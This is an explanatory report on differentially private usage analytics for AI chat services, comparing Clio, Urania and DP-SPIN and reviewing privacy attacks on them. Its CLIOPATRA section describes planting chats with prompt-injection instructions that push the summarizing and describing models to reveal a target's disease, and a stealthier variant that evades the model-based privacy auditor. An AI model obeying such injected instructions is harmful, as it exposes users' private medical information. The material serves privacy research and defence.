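Another reply is that the rule can require outside approval, from a judge for each name or an independent panel for each category. The definitions allow this. Doudalis and colleagues expect some policies to come from legislation, and Asif and colleagues cite European data protection law as allowing people to lose privacy over illegal activity. Outside approval would make it harder for a company or government to add its critics to the list of targets. It would do less to prevent honest mistakes, because a judge who sees only the transcript may misread it as the reviewers did. Confirming that someone really works on vaccines usually means asking an employer, which reveals the investigation.

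Unequal protection is much easier to justify for acting against individuals than for publishing statistics. A company can't close the right 20 accounts under ordinary differential privacy, so it needs some exception. But it can report how many users sought help with a biological weapon by using a fixed category and ordinary noise, if it accepts that a small group may take months to show up. If reviewers then wrongly confirmed a researcher as a target, the researcher would lose the account but would still have the same protection in the published count as everyone else.

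## Experiments in summarizing conversations under differential privacy

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers wrote that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to a tool like Clio, which writes rich descriptions. Liu and colleagues built Urania to test whether such a tool could be made differentially private, and how much detail its descriptions would lose.

### How Urania works

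The company chooses a set of keywords, a number of clusters, a minimum cluster size and a value of ε for each private step. Urania then runs in five steps.

1. A language model summarizes each conversation in at most 20 words, and a smaller model turns the summary into a vector.
2. A private version of k-means computes the cluster centres, using ε_c and δ_c. Ordinary k-means also lists which conversation belongs to which cluster. That list would expose individual conversations, so the private version outputs only the centres.
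3. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, counts the conversations in each cluster and adds noise of scale 1/ε_size. It skips every cluster whose noisy size is below the minimum.
4. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each one from the fixed set of about 200. The system counts how often the model picked each keyword and adds noise of scale 5/ε_hist, because one conversation can change five counts.
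5. A language model sees the keywords with the highest noisy counts and nothing else. From these it writes a title of at most ten words and a two-sentence description.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for a given set of keywords, the whole process is differentially private with

ε = ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist  and  δ = δ_c

The fifth step adds nothing to the total. Let K be the keyword lists from step 4, and K′ the lists the system would produce with one conversation added or removed. Let f be whatever the language model does to turn the lists into text. The text falls in a set S exactly when the lists fall in f⁻¹(S), the set of all lists that f would turn into a member of S. The guarantee already covers every set of lists, so

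Pr[f(K) ∈ S] = Pr[K ∈ f⁻¹(S)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K′ ∈ f⁻¹(S)] + δ

The model's output may also be partly random, but this randomness doesn't depend on the conversations, so the inequality still holds. It holds even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Clio's protection, by contrast, depends partly on a model following a prompt to leave out personal details.

In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Google's blog post about Urania, Knop and Liu (2025) write that the summaries will not contain personal data even if the keywords do. This claim is stronger than the theorem supports. A name that is in the keyword set and comes up in hundreds of conversations can easily pass the noisy tally. The theorem allows this because removing any one conversation would hardly change the result.

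The theorem also takes the keyword set as given. If the company builds the set from the same conversations, that adds to the privacy loss. In the main experiments, Urania picked three to five distinctive words from each conversation, then used private label discovery to find the ones that many conversations shared and a language model to cut those to about 200. Building the set this way used another ε of 1.

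### How many topics survived

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. Clio's code isn't public, so they wrote a simplified version without a privacy guarantee to compare against. This version leaves out some of Clio's features, including the score for concerning content.

The researchers treated the baseline's summaries as correct. A program extracted the topics from both sets of summaries. Topic coverage is the share of the baseline's topics that Urania also found. The privacy budgets in the table are totals for each setting, including 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword set. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a language model preferred Urania's description to the baseline's.

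| Name of the setting | ε for centres | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topic coverage | Private description preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.72 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.46 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.27 | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.08 | 64% |
| No privacy | no noise | no noise | no limit | 0.91 | not tested |

The setting called "high privacy" lost 92% of the topics, and its ε of 5 still allows an observer's odds about a single conversation to grow by a factor of up to 148. The only private setting in the table that kept most of the topics has a total ε of 17, which raises that limit to about 24 million. Even without noise, Urania missed 9% of the topics, perhaps because 200 keywords can't cover everything people talk about.

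Liu and colleagues blame much of the loss on the private clustering. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. With a smaller privacy budget, the algorithm found fewer usable cluster centres and put many of them so far from any conversation that some had no conversations assigned to them.

A simple version of private k-means shows why small groups are at risk. The centre of a cluster is the sum of its vectors divided by their number, and this method adds the privacy noise to the sum. Razeghi used it in a later comparison, with vectors of 64 numbers and length 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6 for a single round of sums, the noise on each number would have a standard deviation of about 4.2. Over 64 numbers, that gives the sum an error of length 34. Dividing by the cluster's size gives an error of 0.017 for a cluster of 2,000 conversations,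 which is harmless. For a cluster of 20 the error is 1.7, and two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the centre could end up almost anywhere.

Urania uses a more sophisticated algorithm from Google's open-source library, so these figures don't apply to it directly. When its total ε dropped from 17 to 14, the number of summaries fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect the clustering systematically excludes certain types of conversation.

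The choice of keywords also affected coverage. At the "low privacy" setting, coverage rose from 0.46 to 0.59 when a language model proposed the keywords from the conversations. A keyword set built entirely from WildChat, another public collection of chats, gave 0.51 and used no privacy budget, which would reduce the total to 13. Each setting has only one figure, so small differences may be due to chance.

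### Why the judges didn't notice

At the strictest setting, Urania lost nearly all the topics, yet the language model preferred its descriptions in 64% of comparisons. Across all settings and keyword sets, the figure ranged from 62% to 70%. Knop and Liu call this surprising and suggest that general, frequent keywords lead to more concise and focused summaries. Tucker-Ray and colleagues, who used Urania to study image generation, cite the preference as evidence that it can extract meaningful insights.

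Both results can be true because the judge never saw a list of topics. In each comparison it read one conversation and two descriptions, Urania's and the baseline's, and chose the one that better captured the conversation. When a topic loses its cluster, its conversations go to the nearest remaining centre. The judge then sees a broad title that fits well enough, and nothing in the comparison shows that a narrower topic has disappeared from the report.

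Rare topics also hardly ever appear in a random sample of conversations. In the running example, 100 of 500 million weekly conversations are about a biological weapon. If a company tested its report with 1,000 such comparisons, the chance that any of them involved the weapon would be about 1 in 5,000.

Another of the paper's measures has the same weakness. For each of Urania's descriptions, Liu and colleagues found the most similar description in the baseline and averaged the similarities, so a report with a single accurate description could score as well as one with many. The average rose slightly, from 0.75 at a total ε of 17 to 0.77 at a total ε of 5, even though the report lost topics.

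Both systems did poorly when the judge scored their descriptions separately, each averaging below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The judge may have overlooked a loss of detail that is visible in individual examples. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The baseline put the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Another user wanted to extract the last character of a file and convert it to hexadecimal. The baseline's title was about scripting and command-line tasks, while Urania's covered software development, version control and educational resources. Liu and colleagues accept that human judges might be better at noticing this loss, and recommend using them in future work.

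### What this means for rare dangers

The study doesn't show whether dangerous topics were among those lost. Liu and colleagues say that their evaluation doesn't identify the missing topics, and they didn't plant a small dangerous cluster to see whether it survived. Adding noise to the cluster centres should make small groups the most likely to disappear, but the experiment didn't measure this.

Even if the dangerous conversations got their own cluster, the description could only use words from the keyword set. Liu and colleagues explain the Russian example this way, saying that "Russian" may not have been in the set. To get in, a word such as "botulinum" would have to appear in enough conversations for private label discovery to release it, and then survive the cut from several thousand words to about 200. The model making that cut is prompted to prioritize common, diverse and representative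 words if it has to choose.

A company could add dangerous words to the keyword set by hand without weakening the privacy guarantee. But the noise added to the keyword counts can still hide those words in a small cluster. At ε_hist = 1 the noise has scale 5, and the largest of 200 such draws is typically about 25. In a cluster of 20 conversations, a keyword that the model picked every time could therefore rank below one it never picked.

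Broad headings can make a danger even harder to spot. Liu and colleagues grouped about 4,000 descriptions under roughly 70 headings so that people could browse them. One heading, "AI Ethics, Harmful Content, and Societal Impact", could cover both a student's essay on regulation and a request for a weapon.

The stated ε also applies to each conversation separately, although Knop and Liu describe it as a limit on the influence of any single user's contributions. At a total ε of 5, someone with 40 conversations has a guarantee of only ε = 200.

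Running the system every week requires new keywords and clusters for new topics. Liu and colleagues leave open how to update both privately as conversations arrive, and nobody has yet shown how to do it.

### Newer methods for clustering and discovery

Since the clustering causes much of the loss, a better algorithm might recover some of the missing topics. *PE-means* (2026) notes that the leading private k-means methods all sum the private data at some stage, so they need enough noise to cover the full range of possible values. Its own method adapts private evolution, in which each record votes for the nearest of several candidate points. The algorithm adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the popular candidates and tries variations of them.

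Voting could help small groups. Each conversation adds one vote regardless of its vector's length, so 20 similar conversations could give a candidate 20 votes against fairly modest noise. They could instead split their votes among several nearby candidates, a problem that *PE-means* examines in a case study. But k-means is meant to reduce the total distance between all records and their centres, and an algorithm can do very well on that measure while ignoring 20 conversations among millions.

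Research on private label discovery uses similar measures. *Missing Mass for Differentially Private Domain Discovery* (2026) proves what its authors believe are the first absolute guarantees of how well such a method works. Earlier results only compared one algorithm with another. Missing mass is the share of the data that belongs to labels the method fails to release. If a company's missing mass is low, its report covers nearly all conversations, but missing all 100 conversations about the biological weapon would raise that figure by only 0.00002%.

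When each user has only one topic, the newer rule from Harrison and Manurangsi reduces to the one that Desfontaines and colleagues had already proved optimal. Better clustering can't overcome the limit set by that rule, so a group of five will still be missing from nearly every report.

### Measuring a fixed list of concepts

Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, avoids both clustering and label discovery. It measures a list of concepts that the company writes in advance.

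The system compares each record with the list and divides a total weight of at most 1 among the closest concepts, up to three in the main experiments. In one of Razeghi's examples, a customer complains about an account that somebody else opened in their name. The system assigns 0.58 to incorrect information on a credit report, 0.27 to a failed investigation and 0.15 to a debt that isn't the customer's. Each user's total weight across all their records can't exceed the contribution bound B.

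In the simplest version, the system adds Laplace noise of scale B/ε to the total for every concept and reports the ten highest. Choosing the ten costs no extra privacy because the totals are already noisy. Razeghi proves that the report contains exactly the right concepts, with probability at least 1 − β, if the gap between the tenth- and eleventh-highest true totals is larger than

2 × (B/ε) × ln(m/β)

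where m is the number of concepts on the list. With 200 concepts, B = 1, ε = 1 and β = 5%, the gap has to be about 17. That is a small number for a service with millions of users.

Another version picks the ten concepts one at a time, at random, weighted strongly toward those with high totals. It adds noise only to the totals of those ten, but it has to split part of the privacy budget across the ten choices. If half of ε = 1 goes to choosing, each choice gets 0.05, and a concept whose total is higher by 100 is only about 12 times as likely to be picked. In Razeghi's tests at small ε, this version lost more than the simple one.

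A language model then writes up the ten noisy totals. It must attach a marker to every concept it mentions so that a program can check the draft. The program rejects a draft that mentions a concept outside the ten, gives a number that doesn't follow from the released figures, or makes a comparison they don't support. If the released total for long waits is 318.4, the program would reject a draft claiming that exactly 612 records mention them. The model can retry up to a set limit, after which the system uses a fixed template.

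Urania has no such check. But a draft can pass the check and still leave out something important, because the program compares it only with the released figures. The program can't detect a complaint that the system put under the wrong concept, or an eleventh concept that mattered more than the ten in the report.

### Results on complaints and reviews

Razeghi tested DP-SPIN on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Amazon reviews of beauty products and Yelp reviews of restaurants, but not on chatbot conversations. A complaint or review usually covers one subject, so it is probably easier to sort into concepts than a chatbot conversation.

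The simple version found common themes well. When the protected unit was everything a reviewer had written and B was 1, the ten concepts it chose had nearly as much total weight as the true top ten at every ε tested. It sometimes chose a concept ranked just below the top ten instead of one just inside it, but this changed the total weight little.

Razeghi also had a language model score the written summaries from 1 to 5. The table gives the average score of three summaries for each method at ε = 1, with single records as the protected unit. The Urania-style system is Razeghi's reconstruction, with ten clusters and a public vocabulary, so we can't infer from its scores how Google's version would have done. The last column gives scores for summaries of plain noisy counts of existing categories.

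| Collection | Score | DP-SPIN | Urania-style system | Noisy category counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Faithfulness | 4.67 | 3.67 | 5.00 |
| Complaints | Insight | 3.67 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Amazon | Faithfulness | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Amazon | Insight | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Yelp | Faithfulness | 5.00 | 3.67 | 5.00 |
| Yelp | Insight | 3.33 | 4.00 | 3.33 |

DP-SPIN's summaries stayed closer to the released figures than the Urania-style ones, but they weren't more insightful. Plain category counts did about as well. Each score is based on three summaries, so only the larger differences mean much.

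These scores can't reveal missing topics either, because the judge compared each summary only with what the system had released. For Amazon, the category counts were the numbers of high, medium and low ratings. Summaries of those three numbers got a perfect 5 for coverage, although they mentioned nothing that reviewers had written about.

The Urania-style system would also have had trouble with a small group, because it dropped clusters with a noisy size below 50. At ε = 1, a cluster of 20 records would pass that test in about 0.6% of runs.

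### The planted concept

Razeghi ran a test with a small group of known size. He added synthetic records on a single theme, such as an invented type of billing dispute, to a collection of real ones, and put the theme on the list of concepts beforehand. He then varied the number of synthetic records and checked how often the theme appeared among the ten in the report.

The theme rarely appeared in the report when there were few planted records, and generally appeared more often as their number grew. Sometimes the theme made the top ten but was missing from the language model's summary.

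The limit of ten concepts probably explains more of this than the privacy noise. In a collection with 2,000 Amazon reviews and 46 concepts, for example, the average concept would have a total of up to 43. A theme with 20 planted reviews would have a total of at most 20, so it would usually miss the top ten even without noise. But at ε = 1 for single reviews, Laplace noise moves a total by more than 3 only 5% of the time, so publishing the theme's total would make the group easy to see.

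A company could fix this without using any more of its privacy budget. The simple version of DP-SPIN adds noise to every total before it picks the highest, so the company could publish all the noisy totals, or always publish the ones for dangerous concepts.

A second problem, harder to see in the results, is that a user's other conversations dilute the dangerous ones. Suppose each of the 20 users who want a biological weapon has 50 conversations in a week, five of them about the weapon. With B = 1, each user adds only 0.1 to the count for that concept, so the group's total is 2, which is too small to tell from noise of scale 1. Raising B to 5 raises the total to 10 but also raises the noise scale to 5, so the group is no easier to detect. A separate count with only the dangerous concepts on the list would avoid this.

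### Discovering clusters or measuring concepts

Razeghi's main argument for fixed concepts is that they make reports comparable. Urania draws new clusters each time it runs, so a cluster about pesticides in March may have no counterpart in April. Conversations about pesticides may also be split among clusters for gardening, farming and chemistry, and the sizes of those clusters don't add up to a total for pesticides. A safety team that wants to know whether a kind of misuse is growing needs a fixed list of concepts.

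But a fixed list can contain only what the people who made it thought of or found in other data. For the Amazon reviews, Razeghi took two-word phrases from a separate set of reviews and kept those that appeared in at least 25 of them. These ranged from "waste money", which appeared in 3,781 reviews, to "skin rash", which appeared in 26. A product safety team would want to hear about a rash, but with two fewer reviews it would not have been on the list.

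A company could use both approaches, with ε = 1 for one discovery report a year and another ε = 1 for the year's quarterly counts of ten named dangers, for a yearly total of 2. Under the earlier assumptions, with each user counting towards one cluster and δ = 10^−6, the discovery report would show groups of about 14 or more. The quarterly counts would have an alarm level of 12. Both would usually catch the group of 20, and the company could add any new danger in the yearly report to the list for the following quarter.

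The figure of 14 assumes that all 20 users' conversations end up under the same label. Urania's results suggest that this assumption is the weak point, since Urania lost more than a quarter of its topics even with a total ε of 17. A company can rely much more on the quarterly counts than on the yearly discovery report until someone plants a small dangerous cluster in a large collection of chats and measures how often a private system finds it.

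## Experiments that attack usage reports

Researchers can measure how much a usage report reveals by attacking it. They run the system many times, including one person's conversation in only some of the runs, and try to tell from the reports which runs included it. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) survey these tests, which they call audits, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*.

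A successful attack sets a lower limit on ε. Rearranging the earlier limit on the true-positive rate gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

If an attack correctly detects that Anna's data was included 30% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 1%, then the system's true ε is at least 3.4, ignoring δ. If a company claimed ε = 1 for that system, either its software has a bug or its proof has a mistake.

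A failed attack proves much less, because someone else may think of a better one. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that a poor choice of test data or guessing method makes the lower limit on ε loose. The number of runs also restricts what an attack can prove. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes in 100 runs with Anna's data and 100 without. The actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 3% and the actual true-positive rate as low as 97%. The attack would therefore only establish that ε is at least about 3.5.

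### A weak attack on Urania

Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Urania. They wrote 99 harmless conversations about food, travel, homework and health, and one sensitive medical conversation. They included the sensitive conversation in half of 200 runs. After each run, they measured how similar it was to the closest published summary. High similarity suggested that the conversation was in the data.

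They reported the attack's AUC, the chance that a random run with the conversation scores higher than a random run without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack reached 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against their simplified version of Clio, which has no privacy guarantee.

Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that differential privacy gives practical protection, but the evidence is very weak. With 100 runs of each kind, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The attack also hardly worked on the unprotected system, so it was too weak to be much of a test of the protected one. The guarantee can't explain the AUC of 0.53, because ε = 21 allows an observer's odds to grow by a factor of 1.3 billion.

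An average such as AUC can also hide a serious leak. An attack that identified the conversation with certainty in 6% of the runs that included it, and guessed in the rest, would have an AUC of 0.53 too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the conversations casually and that a more careful attack might do better against either system.

### Planted strings

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests for a cruder leak, in which a summary repeats a user's exact words. The benchmark generates 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics and, at a rate of 60%, adds canaries, which are invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and short phrases. A program then clusters the conversations, summarizes each cluster and searches the summaries for exact copies of the canaries.

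The main test used summaries that quote example conversations. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96%) leaked at least one. But only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked, so the risk to any one person was small.

Mehta then tried two defences together. The system published only clusters with at least 25 conversations, and a program blanked out anything that looked like contact details or a canary. No canaries leaked, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

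Mehta didn't test the defences separately, but the blanking probably provided nearly all the protection. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries, and only two clusters with canaries had avoided a leak in the undefended run. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 would have leaked if the minimum cluster size had been the only defence.

Tools like Clio have a language model describe the cluster instead of quoting from it, so the 96% doesn't apply to them. The zero doesn't apply either, because the blanking program was designed to recognize the canaries' format. A disease has no standard format, and a description can reveal one without copying anything the user typed.

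### An attack on one person's medical chat

Annamalai and colleagues describe a much stronger attack in *CLIOPATRA*. An outsider who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom wants to learn which disease that person mentioned to an AI assistant. The attack has four stages.

1. The attacker writes a chat containing the known facts, so that its summary will land close to the summary of the target's chat.
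2. The attacker adds instructions aimed at the models in the pipeline, a technique called prompt injection. These are meant to carry the planted text through the summarizing step intact and to make the model that describes the cluster mention any medical history it finds.
3. The attacker submits the chat from fake accounts, one time fewer than the minimum cluster size. With a minimum of 50, the 49 planted chats appear in the report only if the target's chat joins them.
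4. The attacker looks for a cluster that matches the known facts and reads the disease from its description.

The planted chats don't name a disease, so any disease named in the description almost certainly came from the target. If the company keeps its reports internal, the attack also needs an employee willing to read them for this purpose.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio that they built, not Anthropic's system or any real user. They ran it on 1,000 chats from WildChat, with an average of 50 chats per cluster. They generated 100 target chats from synthetic patient records covering 47 diseases and attacked them one at a time. The attacker had the list of diseases and could try out the models Clio used.

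They repeated the experiment with four families of models. The table gives percentages of the 100 targets, except in the last row.

| | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the target's chat revealed the disease | 73 | 39 | 51 | 49 |
| Planted chats joined the target's cluster | 89 | 46 | 52 | 43 |
| Correct disease, using simple text matching | 71 | 37 | 37 | 34 |
| Correct disease, using a language model to read the report | 81 | 44 | 42 | 39 |
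| Attacker gave an answer when allowed to abstain | 65 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Share of those answers that were correct | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An attacker who never saw the report could guess a target's disease correctly 22% of the time from the target's age, gender and symptom. The success rates for simple matching include such guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever no cluster matched. With Claude models, the report revealed the disease of 17 targets, and guessing produced about as many correct answers.

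Those 17 answers are the more serious result because the attacker knew which ones to trust. The attack's design gives good reason to expect such answers to be almost always right, since the cluster normally appears only when the target's chat is in it. However, 17 correct answers out of 17 would also be statistically consistent with a true accuracy of 84%.

Attackers succeed more often when they know more. The success rate for Qwen rose to nearly 100% when the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one, while guessing succeeds about 50% of the time.

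The attack was probably easier because the target chats were synthetic. The researchers required every chat to state the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history, but real users often leave some of these out. They used synthetic chats for ethical reasons and list this choice as a limitation.

The attack also works on other kinds of secrets. In a test with 100 chats about building an app, it recovered a random 24-character access key, too long to guess, from 56 of them. The user in these chats asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made the summary more likely to include it. In the other 44, the summary had left the key out.

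### What happens in larger samples

The attack became much less effective as the sample grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker got an answer for 26 of the 100 targets when Clio analysed 1,000 chats, for 8 at 10,000 chats and for 2 at 100,000. The average cluster still had 50 chats, so a larger sample meant more clusters, and the planted chats landed in the target's cluster less often.

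Two targets out of 100 give only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The attacker answered correctly for both, but an attacker who guessed from five symptoms would be right 53% of the time, and would get both right 28% of the time. The results at 1,000 and 10,000 chats are better evidence that the attacker's answers are reliable.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) warns against judging privacy by the share of people an attack exposes. Its example is a system that publishes one person's record and protects everyone else's. Adding more people makes this system look safer, but does nothing for the person it exposes. The drop from 26 to 2 doesn't come from adding people, because each figure is out of 100 targets. Still, a company with millions of users can't treat a 2% success rate as negligible.

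### Why the model-based check missed it

An auditor model rates each of Clio's descriptions for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that score 1 or 2. Annamalai and colleagues gave this auditor 163 descriptions from which their attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none. More than half got a perfect 5. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for all four model families didn't help.

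The auditor's stated reasons for its high ratings were that the descriptions had no names or places, that many people share an age and gender, and that the symptoms were generic. These points are reasonable, but the auditor was given only the description, which doesn't show that 49 of the 50 chats are fake or that somebody is looking for a person with exactly those symptoms.

A human reviewer might find it odd that a description gives one patient's age and gender. Annamalai and colleagues therefore made a stealthier version of the attack that disguises the description as a request for help with a research paper that happens to mention the disease. With Claude models, the share of descriptions that contained the target's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100% to 15%. The attacker got an answer for 25 targets instead of 26, and every answer was still correct. With Gemma, the number of answers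 fell more, from 37 to 13.

### Why planting beats a minimum size but not noise

An attacker who plants 49 chats is in the same position as the observer who knows 49 members of the rare-illness cluster, so a minimum cluster size of 50 doesn't protect the target.

Differential privacy still protects the target even if the attacker wrote every other conversation. A noisy threshold of 14.1 users, for example, gives ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6. An attacker who plants 49 chats learns nothing useful, because the cluster will almost always appear with or without the target. If the attacker plants only 13, just below the threshold, the cluster will appear in 16% of reports without the target's chat and 44% with it. Seeing the cluster would then multiply the odds that it contains the target's chat by 2.7, the most that ε = 1 allows.

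Cheu and colleagues draw the same distinction for their Google system. They plan to offer minimum group sizes as an option, but only to customers who trust the system's operator, because fabricated inputs can make a group look larger than it is.

Even with noise added to the cluster's size, the description could still name the disease. Urania prevents this by giving the model that writes the description only keywords with high noisy counts. A prompt injection in a planted chat can change that chat's keywords, but its instructions never reach this model.

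Planted chats can still distort a differentially private report. Differential privacy limits the influence of each protected unit, such as an account, but an attacker with 20 fake accounts controls 20 units. Those accounts could make it look as though 20 people had asked for help with a biological weapon when nobody had. Anthropic treats this distortion as a threat to the research, not to privacy.

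Small clusters are the most exposed to planting. In the attacked version of Clio, the model that describes a cluster reads a random sample of 50 summaries, so it is certain to read the target's summary in a cluster of 50. In a cluster of 50,000, it would read the target's summary only once in 1,000 runs and would rarely read any of the 49 planted ones. Rare topics also have few genuine chats, so planted ones make up a larger share of the sample. Someone who asks about an unusual illness or a biological weapon is therefore easier to isolate than someone who asks for a recipe.

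### The attack on a private system

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a simplified version of Urania. This version published every cluster regardless of size and described each one only with keywords, from a set that included all the diseases. These choices made the attack easier. The table gives the share of the attacker's answers that were correct.

| | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
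| Urania, ε = 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |
| Urania, ε = 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
| Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The noise hides the target's disease among false ones. Suppose half of ε goes to the keyword counts and each chat can contribute five keywords. At ε = 25, the noise on each count has scale 0.4. The target's disease has a true count of 1, and on average about two of the other 46 diseases would get a noisy count above 1 by chance, so the attacker can't tell which disease is real. At ε = 50, the average number of false diseases falls to about 0.15, which helps explain why the attack did so much better.

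Even ε = 25 allows an observer's odds to grow by a factor of 72 billion, so the guarantee gave the target almost no protection. The protection observed in this experiment came from how the noise affected this particular attack. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) defends very large values of ε for generative models on similar practical grounds. But an attack designed for Urania might do better, and only a smaller ε would limit every possible attack.

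### Is planting practical?

Damien Desfontaines, who worked on the optimal rule for private label discovery, discussed the attack in his blog post *Research highlight*. He calls it a clever version of an old idea, since researchers have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail against people who can add data. He criticizes Anthropic's original analysis for missing this possibility. But he also says Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic samples the conversations and wasn't sharing the results publicly.

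The second reason no longer holds. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* announced the public release of aggregate data from three outside studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. An outside attacker can now read such results without help from an employee.

In the appendix to that announcement, Anthropic argues that planting chats is possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It says that it samples at random, that it keeps the sampling window secret until a study is over, and that attackers wouldn't know the researchers' question. The planted chats would also have to form a tight cluster that meets the minimum size, and get past automated and human review.

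The paper by Annamalai and colleagues answers several of these points. Its stealthier version of the attack is meant to pass human review, and the auditor missed even the obvious version. To overcome sampling or an unknown minimum size, the attacker can plant more chats and guess only if the report names a disease.

Planting more chats, though, makes the describing model less likely to read the target's summary. Among 100,000 chats with Claude models, 1,000 planted chats ended up in the same cluster as 9% of the targets, compared with 5% for 49 planted chats. But the describing model still read only 50 summaries per cluster, so with 1,000 planted chats it had about a 5% chance of seeing the target's. Overall, it would read the summaries of fewer than one target in 200.

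Sampling is a bigger obstacle than the paper suggests. Suppose a company draws 250,000 conversations from the 500 million in our running example, or one in 2,000. An attacker would have to submit about 98,000 chats to get 49 into the sample. The target's chat would have a one in 2,000 chance of being drawn, no matter how many chats the attacker planted. At the 2% success rate from the test on 100,000 chats, the attack would work about once in 100,000 attempts.

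Anthropic is therefore probably right about the studies it has released. Keeping the timing of studies secret is a weaker defence, because an attacker could plant chats all year, especially if studies became regular. Attackers also don't know what question Anthropic will use to summarise the chats, which may be a stronger defence. The experiments focused on summaries of what the user had asked for, and other questions might produce summaries that never mention a disease.

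But the argument depends on taking a small sample from a huge number of conversations. If a business with 1,000 employees analysed all their chats, sampling would offer no protection, and Annamalai and colleagues consider Clio-like systems inherently unsafe for runs of 1,000 or 10,000 chats. Anthropic's studies left out business customers. Imperial College London's outside audit for Anthropic started from finished clusters, so it couldn't test attacks that plant chats.

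Annamalai and colleagues believe similar attacks could work on the systems OpenAI, Microsoft and Google use for their usage reports, but they haven't tested this. OpenAI uses fixed categories, so an attacker would have no free text to manipulate, but could still plant users to push a small group above the minimum size of 100.

### A setting that reveals Alice's secret

A system that adds noise to all its counts can still leak information if it chooses a setting from the data without adding noise. Cheu and colleagues give an example in which the system caps how many groups each upload can count towards. It sets the cap at the 83rd percentile, the value that 83% of uploads don't exceed.

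Suppose Alice's upload belongs either to the group "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker adds 82 uploads that belong only to "normal" and 17 that belong to both. If the system sorts the number of groups per upload from lowest to highest, the first 82 values are 1 and the last 17 are 2. Alice's value comes 83rd, so the cap is 1 if her upload belongs only to "normal" and 2 if it also belongs to "embarrassing".

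If the system publishes the cap, the attacker can learn Alice's secret from it. The attacker can also infer a hidden cap, because the noise on every count is proportional to it. The attacker knows all the other uploads and can work out how large the noise was. One count would reveal little about the cap, but a report with 100 empty fixed categories would contain 100 samples of pure noise. At ε = 1, their average size would be near 1 if the cap was 1 and near 2 if it was 2, which would leave almost no doubt about Alice's secret.

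Google's system avoids this by estimating the percentile with differential privacy on a random subset of the uploads, then leaving that subset out of the counts. No upload contributes to both steps, so the total ε doesn't increase. Companies need to take similar care if they choose the number of clusters or the minimum size after looking at the conversations.

A routine audit would probably miss this leak. In ordinary data, one person's upload rarely determines the 83rd percentile, so tests with and without Alice's upload would almost always give the same cap. The attack works only because someone studied the algorithm and chose the other 99 uploads to exploit it.

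## What deployed usage reports guarantee and disclose

Google and OpenAI publish usage statistics with a stated ε, and Apple adds noise on its customers' devices before it collects anything. Anthropic publishes much more detailed descriptions without a formal guarantee.

### Google's Recorder app

Recorder is an app on Google's Pixel phones that records, transcribes and summarizes audio. Its developers wanted to know what people record, such as reminders or business meetings, without letting anyone at Google see a transcript. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the system Google built for this. The system takes transcripts only from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting.

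1. The phone encrypts the data and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs allowed to process it.
2. Google's servers store the upload but can't read it. A separate key service holds the decryption key. It runs in a trusted execution environment, sealed hardware designed so that even the machine's operator can't see inside.
3. The key service gives the key only to programs on the list, which run in the same kind of hardware.
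4. There, a small open model called Gemma 3 4B sorts each transcript into a topic.
5. Another program counts the topics, adds noise and releases the noisy counts to Google.

Developers can change the question they ask Gemma as often as they like, because the noise protects the counts whatever the question is. Lagzdin and Ramage say even a question written to single out one user wouldn't expose that user in the statistics.

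The key service also limits how often Google can use an upload. In an example from Cheu and colleagues, the access policy allows each upload to be used in only one result. The service keeps its record of past use in the same database as the keys. If an operator restarted the database to wipe that record and run more queries, the keys would disappear too, and nobody could read the data.

Outsiders can check much of this. A phone uploads data only if the key service's software and the access policy appear in a public log. Anyone can build the programs from Google's published code and compare them with the log. The policy also fixes ε and δ, so Google can't quietly raise them for data it has already collected.

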